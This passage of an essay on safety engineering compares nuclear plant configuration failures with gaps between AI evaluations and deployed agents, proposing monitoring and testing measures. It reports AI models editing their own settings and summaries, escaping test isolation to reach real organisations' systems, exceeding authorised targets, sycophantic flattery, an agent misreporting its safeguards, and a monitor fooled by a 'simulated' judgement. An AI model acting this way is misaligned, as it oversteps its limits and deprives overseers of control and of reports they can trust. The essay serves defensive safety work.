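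Unlike a pump, which cannot open its own breaker, an agent can change its own configuration. An agent with permission to edit files may be able to edit the settings that govern it, and one that can launch programs may be able to start another agent under different settings. It may do so without bad intentions, simply because changing a setting looks like the quickest way to finish the task. Claude Code limits the risk by treating writes to certain protected locations more strictly than other edits, except in the mode that skips all prompts. OpenAI has recorded 27 instances of a model altering the summaries from which it continues its work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

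This also complicates the earlier way of telling a faulty procedure from a departure from procedure, which was to imagine a crew that carries out every written step exactly. An agent has few written steps and works out the rest as it goes. It is therefore both the equipment and part of the crew, and nobody can examine its full procedure before it starts. An operator can review the settings at the start of a task, but they may change before the agent finishes.

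## Why AI evaluations miss deployment configurations

Much of the evidence that an AI model's safeguards work comes from *evaluations*, the tests developers run before releasing the model. Every evaluation runs the model in a *harness*, the test's version of a scaffold, which gives the model its prompts and tools, limits how long it can work and records what it does. Testers also decide which safeguards to switch on.

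A test of whether an agent asks before it deletes anything might go like this:

1. Testers write tasks in which deleting files would be a tempting shortcut.
2. For each task, the harness sets up a fresh folder of invented files and gives the model its instructions.
3. The model works until it finishes or reaches a limit on steps, time or text.
4. A program, another model or a person reads the record and marks whether the agent asked.
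5. The testers average the marks.

The average estimates *p(c)*, the chance that the safeguard works, for only one configuration, the harness. The failure rate in use depends on all the configurations that users create. In the earlier example, the agent mostly deletes without asking once compaction has removed its instruction. If no test task is long enough to trigger compaction, testers will find a failure rate of about 1 per cent, while the rate in use is 7.9 per cent. Testing 10,000 such tasks instead of 100 would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 1 per cent.

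### How tests differ from use

| Difference | Typical test | Typical use | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run length | Minutes or hours, with a fixed limit | Sometimes days | Instructions that disappear when the scaffold summarises the conversation |
| Amount of data | A few invented records | A whole inbox or database | Limits that only large inputs reach |
| Serving software | One version, on a few machines | Several kinds of hardware and frequent changes | Requests that go to a wrongly configured server |
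| Monitors and filters | Often off | On, if the launch procedure attaches them | Whether they are attached, and whether anyone receives the alerts |
| Updates | Everything fixed for the test | Prompts, tools and code that may change the next day | Any fault that a later change introduces |

Evaluations miss deployment configurations partly because testers have little time. Irregular, which tests models for several leading AI developers, typically has 48 to 72 hours before a release to run at least thousands of simulations, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. A fault that takes a week of continuous running to develop can't appear in that time, just as a one-hour trial of a Patriot battery would not have revealed a clock error that mattered after 20 hours.

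### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so a model must work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize runs the test, and its *Results* lists a score of 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. That run used a "provider adapter", which lets the model use its maker's memory-management features. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same model scored 70.3 per cent on the standard harness.

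OpenAI had already worked out why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the standard harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes keeping the reasoning and using compaction instead of dropping messages, as OpenAI does in its own products. With these changes, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote only a sixth as much text.

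The size of the effect varies a lot between models:

| Model | Standard harness | Higher published score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness but lower in the right-hand column. ARC Prize doesn't list the setup behind Fable's 97.7 per cent, but it was presumably also a provider adapter.

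The effect of one setting can also depend on another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the previous Astra model at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. Scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, but only from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with the adapter. A tester who used only the standard harness would have concluded that the effort setting was very important, although it makes little difference with the adapter.

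These scores measure ability and show how much a result can depend on the setup, but no safeguard failed in these tests. A setting that improves ability can also weaken a safeguard, and a puzzle score would show only the improvement. For example, compaction helped the models remember the games, but it probably also removed the instruction that protected Summer Yue's inbox.

### Faults that evaluations missed

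In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that serve Claude to users made some of its answers worse, even though the model was still the one Anthropic had evaluated. Anthropic described the faults that September in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third appeared after engineers changed the code that picks each next word, which exposed a compiler bug.

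The routing fault at first affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to how the system distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

Averaging would also make a fault that misroutes requests hard to see. If a misrouted request is 10 percentage points less likely to get a right answer, and 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, the average score falls by 0.08 points. On a test of 1,000 questions with a score of around 80 per cent, chance typically moves the result by more than a point. Even if 16 per cent of requests were misrouted, the score would fall by only 1.6 points, which is easy to dismiss as noise.

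The harm in this case was bad answers, not a disabled safety function. But many monitors are also language models, and a monitor would presumably get worse too if its requests went to the wrong servers. People would be less likely to notice, because hardly anyone reads a monitor's verdict that an action is fine, whereas users complained about Claude's answers because they could read them.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations that decided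 the release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead.

The evaluations in this case did not cover one kind of behaviour, so they would have missed the problem even if they had been run inside ChatGPT. The gap between testing and deployment that people often cite is therefore only partly the explanation.

Before releasing its models, Anthropic had never tested them on a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. It built one in 2026, after the incidents described below. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models in roughly 30 per cent. Anthropic is unsure how far to trust these numbers, because the exercise is a simulation and the models said so before acting. If 80 per cent is close to right, the behaviour was the usual result in an untested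 situation, and a small number of runs would have revealed it.

OpenAI also built a new test after an incident of its own. The company's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. However, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards, so 48 per cent is not the rate for the product that customers used.

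### When the test environment is not isolated

Testers switch off safeguards to find out what a model could do without them. This is a bypass, much like a block on safety injection, and it is reasonable if something else prevents harm. In some cybersecurity tests, the model's task is to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Isolation prevents harm in these tests by keeping the test machines from reaching real ones. Isolation is therefore a safety function, and a demand on it occurs when a model tries to reach something outside the test.

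In 2026, some of Irregular's tests were missing a safety function, isolation from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the open connection. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, covering six runs, in which a model had reached real organisations' systems.

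Nothing had broken, so in the earlier model *H* was true and *c* was outside *S*. In the incident that prompted the review, by contrast, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment with no direct internet access by exploiting an unknown flaw in a piece of software, according to ComplexDiscovery. This case also differs from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which had deliberately given a model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* points out. Better software security might have stopped OpenAI's models, but it would not have closed a connection that was already open.

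#### Why the open connection went unnoticed

Most runs did not test the isolation, because the target was inside the test network and the model looked for it there. According to Irregular, the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Monitoring also worked badly, because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks that the model is supposed to make.

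By Anthropic's figures, about one run in 23,500 was affected. At that rate, a batch of 5,000 runs has a 19 per cent chance of including an affected run, and it takes about 70,000 runs to raise the chance to 95 per cent. These numbers are rough, because the review covered many kinds of test and the rate was probably higher in the faulty environments. They also apply only if testers wait for a model to find the internet access. A tester who tried to load an outside web page from one of the machines would have had a good chance of finding it immediately.

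Like a faulty position indicator, the prompt's statement that there was no internet access led both people and models to assume that the connection was closed when it was open. Anthropic first concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the prompt. After a longer investigation, it decided that this conclusion had been too generous, and that the models had also explained away good evidence that the systems were real. It still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

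One scenario had a second hidden fault. Irregular had given an invented company a name that matched a real web domain. It normally checks for such matches but missed this one because the domain was not widely known. Even a perfect check can become outdated, since anyone can register a matching domain later. The test would then leave *S* even though the people who run it had changed nothing.

#### One evaluator, several developers

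Models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached outside organisations during tests with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). This resembles a common-cause failure because all three developers had arranged outside testing with the same evaluator.

Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic reports that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Withdrawing one scenario may have been enough if Irregular is right, but if Anthropic is right, the problem was in network settings that several scenarios shared, and every other scenario with those settings needed checking. Anthropic's account is more detailed and probably more reliable.

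Both companies accept that they did not communicate clearly about the setup. Irregular now plans to document each test's assumptions with its customers. Jahanian found a similar communication gap between the owners and suppliers of industrial shutdown systems.

#### The review missed some runs too

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April.

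But the 141,006 runs were only those in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The company had relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a set of runs that also had access. Staff came across the missed runs in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator that is to investigate the incidents. The missed runs contained a fourth incident, from January.

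Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, this time without assuming which runs had been online. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly reassuring about past runs, though the Claude model that reviewed the records is from the same family as the models under investigation.

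### The case for fixed setups

Standard harnesses are still useful alongside tests of models as deployed. ARC Prize gives every model the same minimal interface so that differences in scores reflect the models and not the engineering around them. A harness built for one task can make a model look much more capable than it is. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that with a harness people had built by hand for one game environment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent in that environment and 0 per cent in an unfamiliar one.

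A fixed setup also lets developers compare a model with its predecessor. If the model and the harness both change and the failure rate doubles, nobody can tell which change was responsible. And developers can't test every deployment configuration, just as reactor designers can't analyse every configuration state.

OpenAI argues that evaluations should use the settings in its products, because these best match real use. The argument is sound for anyone choosing a product, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in the settings that tripled its score. ARC Prize publishes both results with clear labels, which seems better than choosing one. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, OpenAI advertised 99.9 per cent, while ARC Prize also published the 62.7 per cent from its standard harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

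Fixed test setups are harder to justify for evaluating safeguards than for comparing models. A harness that differs from real use is acceptable for comparing two models, provided it does not favour either. But anyone deciding whether an agent may handle customer records needs to know the failure rate in that deployment, which a fair ranking of models does not provide.

### Missing evidence on deployed configurations

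ARC Prize's paired scores show how changing the setup affects a model's ability. The accounts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular include no similar comparison for a safeguard. Testers would need to measure how often the safeguard works in the harness and then in the product, using the same model and tasks, and include the long sessions and large inputs that ordinary users create. Anthropic says that building evaluations representative of a system's behavior in deployment is an open research problem.

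Even good values of *p(c)* would not be enough without P(*c*), the share of real demands that arise in each configuration. Developers could use their own records to estimate some of these shares, such as how many deletions follow a compaction or how many jobs run without a monitor, but outside testers cannot because they don't have those records.

Anthropic came closest to testing deployed safeguards when it checked whether its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. In July it had stated that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. The later check supports this for Claude Fable 5's cyberattack classifiers, which would have blocked all three incidents, but the classifiers that screen actions in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked only two. A new monitor that reviews the model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because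 it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning.

These results are useful, and the last one is worrying. But because the testers give the record to the monitor themselves, a check like this shows only whether the monitor recognises an attack, not whether a routine job has a monitor attached.

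## Ways to find and prevent these failures

The easiest measure is to record what each safety function needs, such as a monitor attached to a job or a pipe full of water. Most of the other measures depend on this record, because nobody can check whether a requirement is met until someone has written it down.

### Recording the states each function needs

For every safety function, engineers list the states it needs and the operating modes in which it needs them. They then go through each procedure step by step, recording what each step changes and carrying those changes forward. If a step removes a needed state, the procedure has to restore it before the plant needs the function.

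At Palo Verde, a list of the conditions that emergency core cooling depends on would have included a full sump pipe, since the pump calculations already assumed one. Checking the quarterly valve test procedure against that list would have shown that one step emptied the pipe and no step refilled it. System-theoretic process analysis can help complete such a list.

The same method works for an AI agent. Suppose a company has an agent clean up its storage overnight, with two safeguards. The agent must ask for approval before deleting anything, but this safeguard works only if the deletion tool is not pre-approved. A monitor can also block deletions, but only in jobs it is attached to. The company requires at least one working safeguard wherever an agent can delete files.

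| Step | First job: prompt | First job: monitor | Second job: prompt | Second job: monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start the agent with the standard settings | works | works | | |
| 2. Pre-approve the file tool, because nobody is awake to answer prompts | off | works | | |
| 3. The agent starts a second job, which copies the tool list but gets no monitor | off | works | **off** | **none** |
| 4. In the morning, cancel the pre-approval in the first job | works | works | **off** | **none** |

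Steps 2 and 3 each look acceptable when approved separately, because step 2 appears to be covered by the monitor and step 3 by the prompt. Together they leave the second job with no monitor and no prompt, and the morning clean-up doesn't reach it. The company could fix this by having the launch procedure attach a monitor or by not letting new jobs inherit pre-approvals.

American nuclear weapons facilities have long had to keep a similar record. Their contractors write down the conditions on which safety depends and turn them into operating requirements for staff. Heffner, Sautman and colleagues (2020), in *Violations of the Nuclear Safety Basis*, reviewed the results for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent oversight body. They found that contractors did not always recognise or report when a facility was operating outside the approved conditions, and that in some areas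 a facility could do so indefinitely.

Part of the problem was that most sites still followed a 1994 standard that let contractors leave some assumptions out of the operating requirements. Those assumptions still applied, but operators could miss them because they learn about controls mainly from the requirements. A 2014 version of the standard puts more emphasis on protecting significant assumptions.

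The older standard left things out because too many formal requirements would be hard to manage and would distract from the important ones. That is a fair objection to giving operators a list of 5,000 conditions, but it applies less to a matrix that procedure writers consult on a computer.

A more serious weakness is that the matrix contains only known dependencies. A matrix built from the breaker list at Turkey Point in 2003 would have left out auxiliary feedwater too.

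### Testing combinations of settings

A test can reveal an undocumented dependency if it puts the system in the right state. Ten two-way settings have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is usually too many to try. *Combinatorial testing* uses fewer tests, on the assumption that most failures depend on only a few settings. To find failures that depend on two settings, testers need only make sure that the tests together include all four combinations of values for every pair of settings.

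For ten settings, six tests can do this, and no smaller number will. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, describe a construction that gives the following set, where 1 means on and 0 means off:

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
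| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each setting is on in exactly three of tests 2 to 6, and no two settings are on in the same three. Any two settings, such as B and H, are both off in test 1. They are also both on in at least one test (test 3 for B and H), because two groups of three chosen from five tests must overlap. Because the two groups differ, each setting is also on in some test where the other is off.

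#### What pairs miss

Any three settings have eight combinations, so six tests must miss at least two of them. How much this matters depends on how many settings real failures involve. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collect data from several kinds of software. The table gives the percentage of failures that need no more than a certain number of settings or inputs:

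| Type of software | One | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four | Up to five | Up to six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

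Testing every pair would therefore have caught between 53 and 97 per cent of these failures. According to Lawrence and colleagues, ten settings need 12 tests to cover every group of three and 24 to cover every group of four. In these data, covering groups of four would have caught at least 89 per cent, a high proportion for 24 tests out of a possible 1,024.

NIST has not yet seen a failure that involved more than six factors, but the data come mostly from faults that people noticed and traced. They could miss a failure that needs eight unusual conditions at once, because it would seldom happen and investigators might not work out all eight. The aircraft figures come instead from errors that researchers planted.

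The disabled start at Turkey Point in 1997 involved two breakers and two flags, so tests that covered only pairs could easily have missed it. Testing all 16 combinations might not have helped either. With both breakers open and both flags green, no start is the correct result if operators have stopped both pumps on purpose, so a tester who looked only at the breakers and flags would have recorded a pass.

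Testers can easily produce inputs, but they also need to know the right output for each. Kuhn and colleagues call this the oracle problem. A crash is easy to recognise, but when a safety function does nothing, it is not easy to tell whether it should have acted.

Testers also have to choose the settings. A set of combinations would have included an empty pipe at Palo Verde only if someone had listed it. They must also reduce quantities such as running time to a few values, and a Patriot tester who chose one hour and eight hours would have missed a failure that began at about 20 hours.

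Plants would have to run these tests on a simulator or a model of the circuit, because nobody is going to put a working reactor through 24 unusual states. Software is much easier to test this way, and NIST's testing tool has users in aerospace, finance and industrial control. *Combinatorial Security Testing* (Simos, Leithner and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of using the approach to find security flaws.

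For AI agents, the ten settings might include the permission mode, the pre-approved tools, whether compaction has happened and whether the monitor responds in time. An agent's behavior varies from run to run, so each combination needs to be tested many times.

### Sampling from real operation

Combinatorial tests give rare and common states equal weight, so they do not show how often a safety function will fail. Testers can estimate this by sampling tests at random from the demands that arise in real use.

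If the function fails with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence choose *n* so that this chance is only 5 per cent:

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

It takes about 30,000 tests without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a safety function fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Wright point out that if a test fails, developers of safety-critical software normally have to remove the fault, and they must then decide how long the next failure-free run should be.

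Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2014), in *Development of a Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Software Reliability*, tried this on a control system at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. The system can shut the reactor down if something goes wrong in the cooling loop of an experiment. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took the 200 leading combinations of component failures from the reactor's risk model and drew 10,000 samples, with likelier combinations coming up more often.
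2. They varied the details of each sample. For example, a valve could take anything from 15 to 45 seconds to close.
3. They simulated the resulting pressures, flows and temperatures.
4. They fed these to the control system as if from real sensors, and checked whether it sent the shutdown signal within the expected time.

They aimed for a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and calculated that 10,000 failure-free tests would be enough to show it. This is fewer than 30,000 because they assumed at the start that every failure probability was equally likely, and required only the average estimate to be 1 in 10,000. With 95 per cent confidence, 10,000 failure-free tests rule out only probabilities above about 3 in 10,000. They also calculated that, because the reactor has another shutdown system, 136 failure-free tests would be enough to show that the software adds little to the reactor's risk.

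#### States that are not in the sample

Chu and colleagues assumed full power in every test. They also gave dummy values to the signals that the protective functions do not use, which cut the number of signals from a few hundred to 14. Both choices were sensible for a trial of the method, but their 10,000 tests would have missed a fault that appears only at half power, and running more tests at full power would not reveal it.

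In general, if a share *q* of real demands comes in states that the tests leave out, then

P(failure) = (1 − q) × P(failure in tested states) + q × P(failure in untested states).

The tests measure only one of those two probabilities. Suppose testers at the plant in the earlier example, which blocks both trains for one week a year, draw all their tests from the other 51 weeks. After 30,000 clean tests they can claim a failure probability below 0.0001, but the real figure is at least 0.019, or 190 times that limit. Sampling from the whole year would help far more than adding tests from those 51 weeks, because 155 tests would then have a 95 per cent chance of including the blocked week.

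Developers of AI agents are well placed to test for these failures, since they can replay tasks from their own records on copies of the data, with their users' permission. They should sample individual deletions or payments rather than sessions, because a random sample of sessions would consist mostly of short ones, and the riskiest actions may come late in a few long ones. Old records also don't cover tools that the company connects later.

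### Checking the state that is actually there

A test cannot detect a mistake that someone makes after the test. The usual defence is *independent verification*, in which a second person checks the position of a valve or switch.

Independent verification failed twice on the same valve at Comanche Peak, a nuclear plant in Texas. The valve closes off a test line in the auxiliary feedwater system. If it is open, some of the water meant for the steam generators goes down the test line instead. In 1991, staff found it a quarter of a turn open despite independent verification. According to Lydell, it was open for 336 hours, or two weeks. The plant told its operators to make sure the valve was closed, studied whether vibration could have moved it, and put a lock on it.

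TU Electric's *Motor Driven Auxiliary Feedwater Pump Test Line Isolation Valve Mispositioned* (1992) reports that staff closed and locked the pump's test line valve after a test on 2 July 1992, and an independent check confirmed that it was closed. When the reactor tripped on 20 July and the pump had to run, an operator noticed that it was putting out about 100 gallons a minute more than the steam generators were receiving. He suspected the flow meters, which technicians spent a day checking, and then sent someone to look at the valve. It was three-eighths of a turn open, with the lock's seal intact. The pump was considered to have been out of service for 19 days, although the plant's other auxiliary pumps were available and could have done the job.

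The cause was that staff could not reliably tell when the valve was shut. They judged by feel, which was unreliable because the large handwheel turned the valve through three shafts and four gearboxes. They also closed the valve after stopping the pump, as the procedure required, so there was no flow to show that it was still open.

If the first person leaves a valve in the wrong position once in 100 times and the second person misses one error in ten, the valve will end up wrong once in 1,000 times. But if both rely on the same misleading handwheel, the second person will miss almost every error, and the rate will stay close to once in 100. The lock may have made things worse, because routine position checks at American plants generally skip locked valves.

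TU Electric solved this by closing the valve with the pump running and having the control room confirm that flow in the test line dropped to zero. This is a much better check because it measures whether the valve stops the flow. It also gives the second person a different source of information, which is more useful than having a third person check the same handwheel.

In the figures that Bridges and Thomas use, two trains are 50 times less likely to both end up disabled if different people work on them than if one person works on both with the first result in view. Roche and Summers (2019), in *A Practical Approach to Preventing Systematic Error*, see no evidence that separate teams or staggered tests solve the problems technicians complain about most, such as poor procedures and out-of-date documents. They seem right about faulty procedures, since two teams with the same wrong instructions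 will make the same mistake, but separate teams should still help against slips.

#### Displays and alarms

A status display can show that a safety function is disabled without anyone having to check. Lydell lists a 1984 event at the Kewaunee plant in which a switch was left in the wrong position for about 360 hours, disabling an automatic change of water supply for emergency cooling. He attributes the event partly to a deficient status display.

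The most useful display would show whether the *function* is available, because operators may not know what a particular flag or breaker does. At Turkey Point in 1997, a simple circuit could have compared each main pump's breaker with its flag and lit a sign reading "auxiliary feedwater may not start" whenever a running pump had a green flag. The sign would also have lit when the automatic start still worked, since the start was disabled for only 38 of the 2,560 hours, but turning the switch would have cleared the sign within minutes.

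However, it is easy to install too many alarms. At one plant in 1987, the whole reactor protection system became unavailable during preparations for a test. Lydell reports that the operators did not realise what had happened, even though the control room received alarm signals. Crews who see dozens of alarms lit every day, as at Three Mile Island, learn to ignore them.

One way to limit the number of alarms is to sound one only when the plant enters a mode that needs the missing function. At Trojan, a block on safety injection was fine in cold shutdown, so the alarm could have stayed silent for weeks and then sounded as the crew began to heat the reactor through Mode 4. The check has to come before the mode change. NRC's *Enforcement Conference Pertaining to Safety System Misalignments Upon Entry into Mode 3* (1992) concerns Comanche Peak, where staff found valves in two safety systems out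 of position on entering hot standby, when the plant already needed them.

Whenever an AI agent gains access to live data, its scaffold could similarly show which safeguards are in force. The scaffold should take this information from the settings it is applying, not from what the agent reports, which was wrong in the Replit case.

### Bypasses that clear themselves

People will keep using bypasses because they often have to. Roche and Summers recommend that process plants allow bypasses only with substitute protection and a time limit. They also assessed the Buncefield depot against a checklist of 61 factors that promote maintenance errors and found 28 of them in published accounts. This is suggestive, but they knew the depot had exploded and did not compare it with one that had not.

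Unlike a written time limit, a timer or an interlock does not depend on somebody remembering it. Suppose a crew blocks a safety function four times a year and once forgets to remove the block for 90 days, leaving the function unavailable for about a quarter of the year. With a timer that cancels each block after 12 hours, the four blocks would add up to at most 48 hours, or about 0.5 per cent of the year.

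At North Anna, closing the reactor trip breakers cleared the block, but a crew might not close them until long after the block was no longer needed. It would have been better for the block to clear when the condition that required it ended.

Automatic clearing is dangerous if people are relying on the bypass for their own safety. A breaker that closes itself after 12 hours could electrocute an electrician working on the circuit. In those cases, the system should remind people that the bypass is in place and prevent the plant from moving to a mode that needs the equipment, but leave the breaker open. A timer can also cancel a block in the middle of a job and cause an unwanted pump start, so operators need a way to deliberately renew the block.

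#### Stopping when a safeguard is missing

A stronger design stops the activity when its safeguard is disabled. At Buncefield, the incoming pipeline valves could have been designed to stay open only while a signal confirmed that the high-level switch was in its working position. Lowering the lever would then have stopped deliveries immediately instead of going unnoticed until the tank overflowed.

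Fail-safe designs cause false stops. If a sensor on the lever failed, the depot would turn away fuel unnecessarily. False stops also encourage people to defeat the safeguard, so a fail-safe design that stops work every day may be less safe after a year than a weaker one that people leave alone.

Retrying the monitor once before blocking an agent's action takes little extra work and reduces false stops. In the earlier example, the agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day and the monitor times out on one call in 500, so a scaffold that blocks the action after each timeout will stop work four times a day. With one retry, if the timeouts are random, both attempts fail once in 250,000 calls, or about every four months. The agent still stops, correctly, when the monitor is really down, because both attempts fail. The scaffold could also let the agent continue to read files and block only deletions, payments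 and other actions that are hard to reverse.

In the mode where Claude Code never prompts anyone, it already blocks any action that has not been pre-approved. Making those pre-approvals expire at the end of a task would be a natural addition.

### Testing AI safeguards in place

Companies can test agents' safeguards in live use without flooding a building, which is a large advantage over reactors. Most of the measures in this section are proposals, and OpenAI's monitoring safety cases are also still planned.

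#### Harmless test inputs

To test the whole chain, a company could put a worthless file in an agent's workspace and send a request to delete it through the same path as any other tool call. Either the approval prompt should appear or the monitor should block the call, and the alert should reach a named person who acknowledges it. Calling the monitor directly would test only whether it classifies the request correctly. The company should not change any settings before the test, since that would be preconditioning.

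Sending the request directly tests the scaffold and the monitor, but not whether the model requests confirmation before deleting. Testing that requires a second test, using a task in which deleting the file would be a tempting shortcut.

A test input can reveal a missing monitor only in the job that receives it. If 2 per cent of jobs start without a monitor, a company would have to test 149 randomly chosen jobs for a 95 per cent chance of hitting one. Comparing a list of all running jobs with a list of those the monitor covers would work better. The first list should come from an independent source, such as the bill for computing time, because a list kept by the launch software would probably omit the same jobs.

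"Harmless" also needs checking, as Irregular's accidental use of a real web domain showed.

#### A record of every configuration

Each run should have a record of the model and scaffold versions, the permission mode and rules, the tools, the monitor, and where the monitor's alerts went. Agents and users change settings during a run, so the scaffold should add an entry before each risky action with the current settings and the safety instructions still in the model's input.

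If each record had included a field for internet access, Anthropic could have run a simple query in 2026 instead of searching 481 million records. But the harness must fill in this field by measuring access. If it had copied the value from the test's specification, every record would have wrongly shown no connection.

These records would also show how often demands arise in each configuration, which outside testers don't know. Companies need to protect the records from the agent itself, and they can't simply publish them because they may contain customers' private data.

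#### Evaluation in the deployed scaffold

The most direct way to find gaps between the harness and the product is to run the same tasks in both. In the earlier example, an agent deleted without approval 1 per cent of the time in the harness and 7.9 per cent in use. With 300 attempted deletions in each, testers would expect about three failures in the harness and 24 in the product, a difference that should be easy to notice. ARC Prize already publishes paired scores of this sort for puzzles. To test safeguards this way, testers would have to recreate long sessions and large inboxes on copies of real data, and isolate those copies from everything else.

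#### Rechecking after changes

An evaluation applies only to the configuration that the testers used, so a change to the model, the scaffold, the tools or the serving software should trigger a new check. A company that updates its software several times a day cannot run a full evaluation after every change, but it could run a few harmless test inputs each time and a full evaluation after major changes. The quick check would probably catch a monitor that an update had disconnected, but it would not catch a rise in failures from 1 to 3 per cent.

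### Cost, disruption and faults caused by testing

The job comparison needs little more than two lists, but testing combinations of settings costs more, because ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 runs without a failure for each combination. Six combinations need 1,794 runs and 24 need 7,176. At a dollar a run, any company that sells agents can afford the larger set. For day-long tasks at 100 dollars a run, the larger set would cost more than 700,000 dollars, and companies would have to reserve it for agents that can do serious damage.

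Disruption is a stronger objection to testing in industry, where a test can trip a reactor or take a pump out of service, so it makes sense to begin with paper checks and simulators. But some of the best measures require almost no downtime. Comanche Peak, for example, only had to close a valve before stopping a pump instead of afterwards.

Testing can introduce faults of its own. With agents, for example, staff who get tired of test alerts may install a filter to hide them, and the filter may hide real alerts too.

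Because a test can itself disable a monitor, whether testing is worthwhile depends on how often the monitor would otherwise fail and how soon somebody would notice. Suppose a monitor becomes disconnected once a month and nobody notices for two weeks, so that it is out of action nearly half the time. Hourly tests would reduce that to 0.07 per cent of the time, because each gap would last half an hour on average. If one test in 1,000 disconnects the monitor until the next test, that adds 0.1 per cent, and the monitor is still far more reliable than it was without tests. But if the monitor would otherwise fail once in ten years and somebody would notice within a day, it would be out of action only 0.03 per cent of the time without tests, and hourly testing would make it less reliable.
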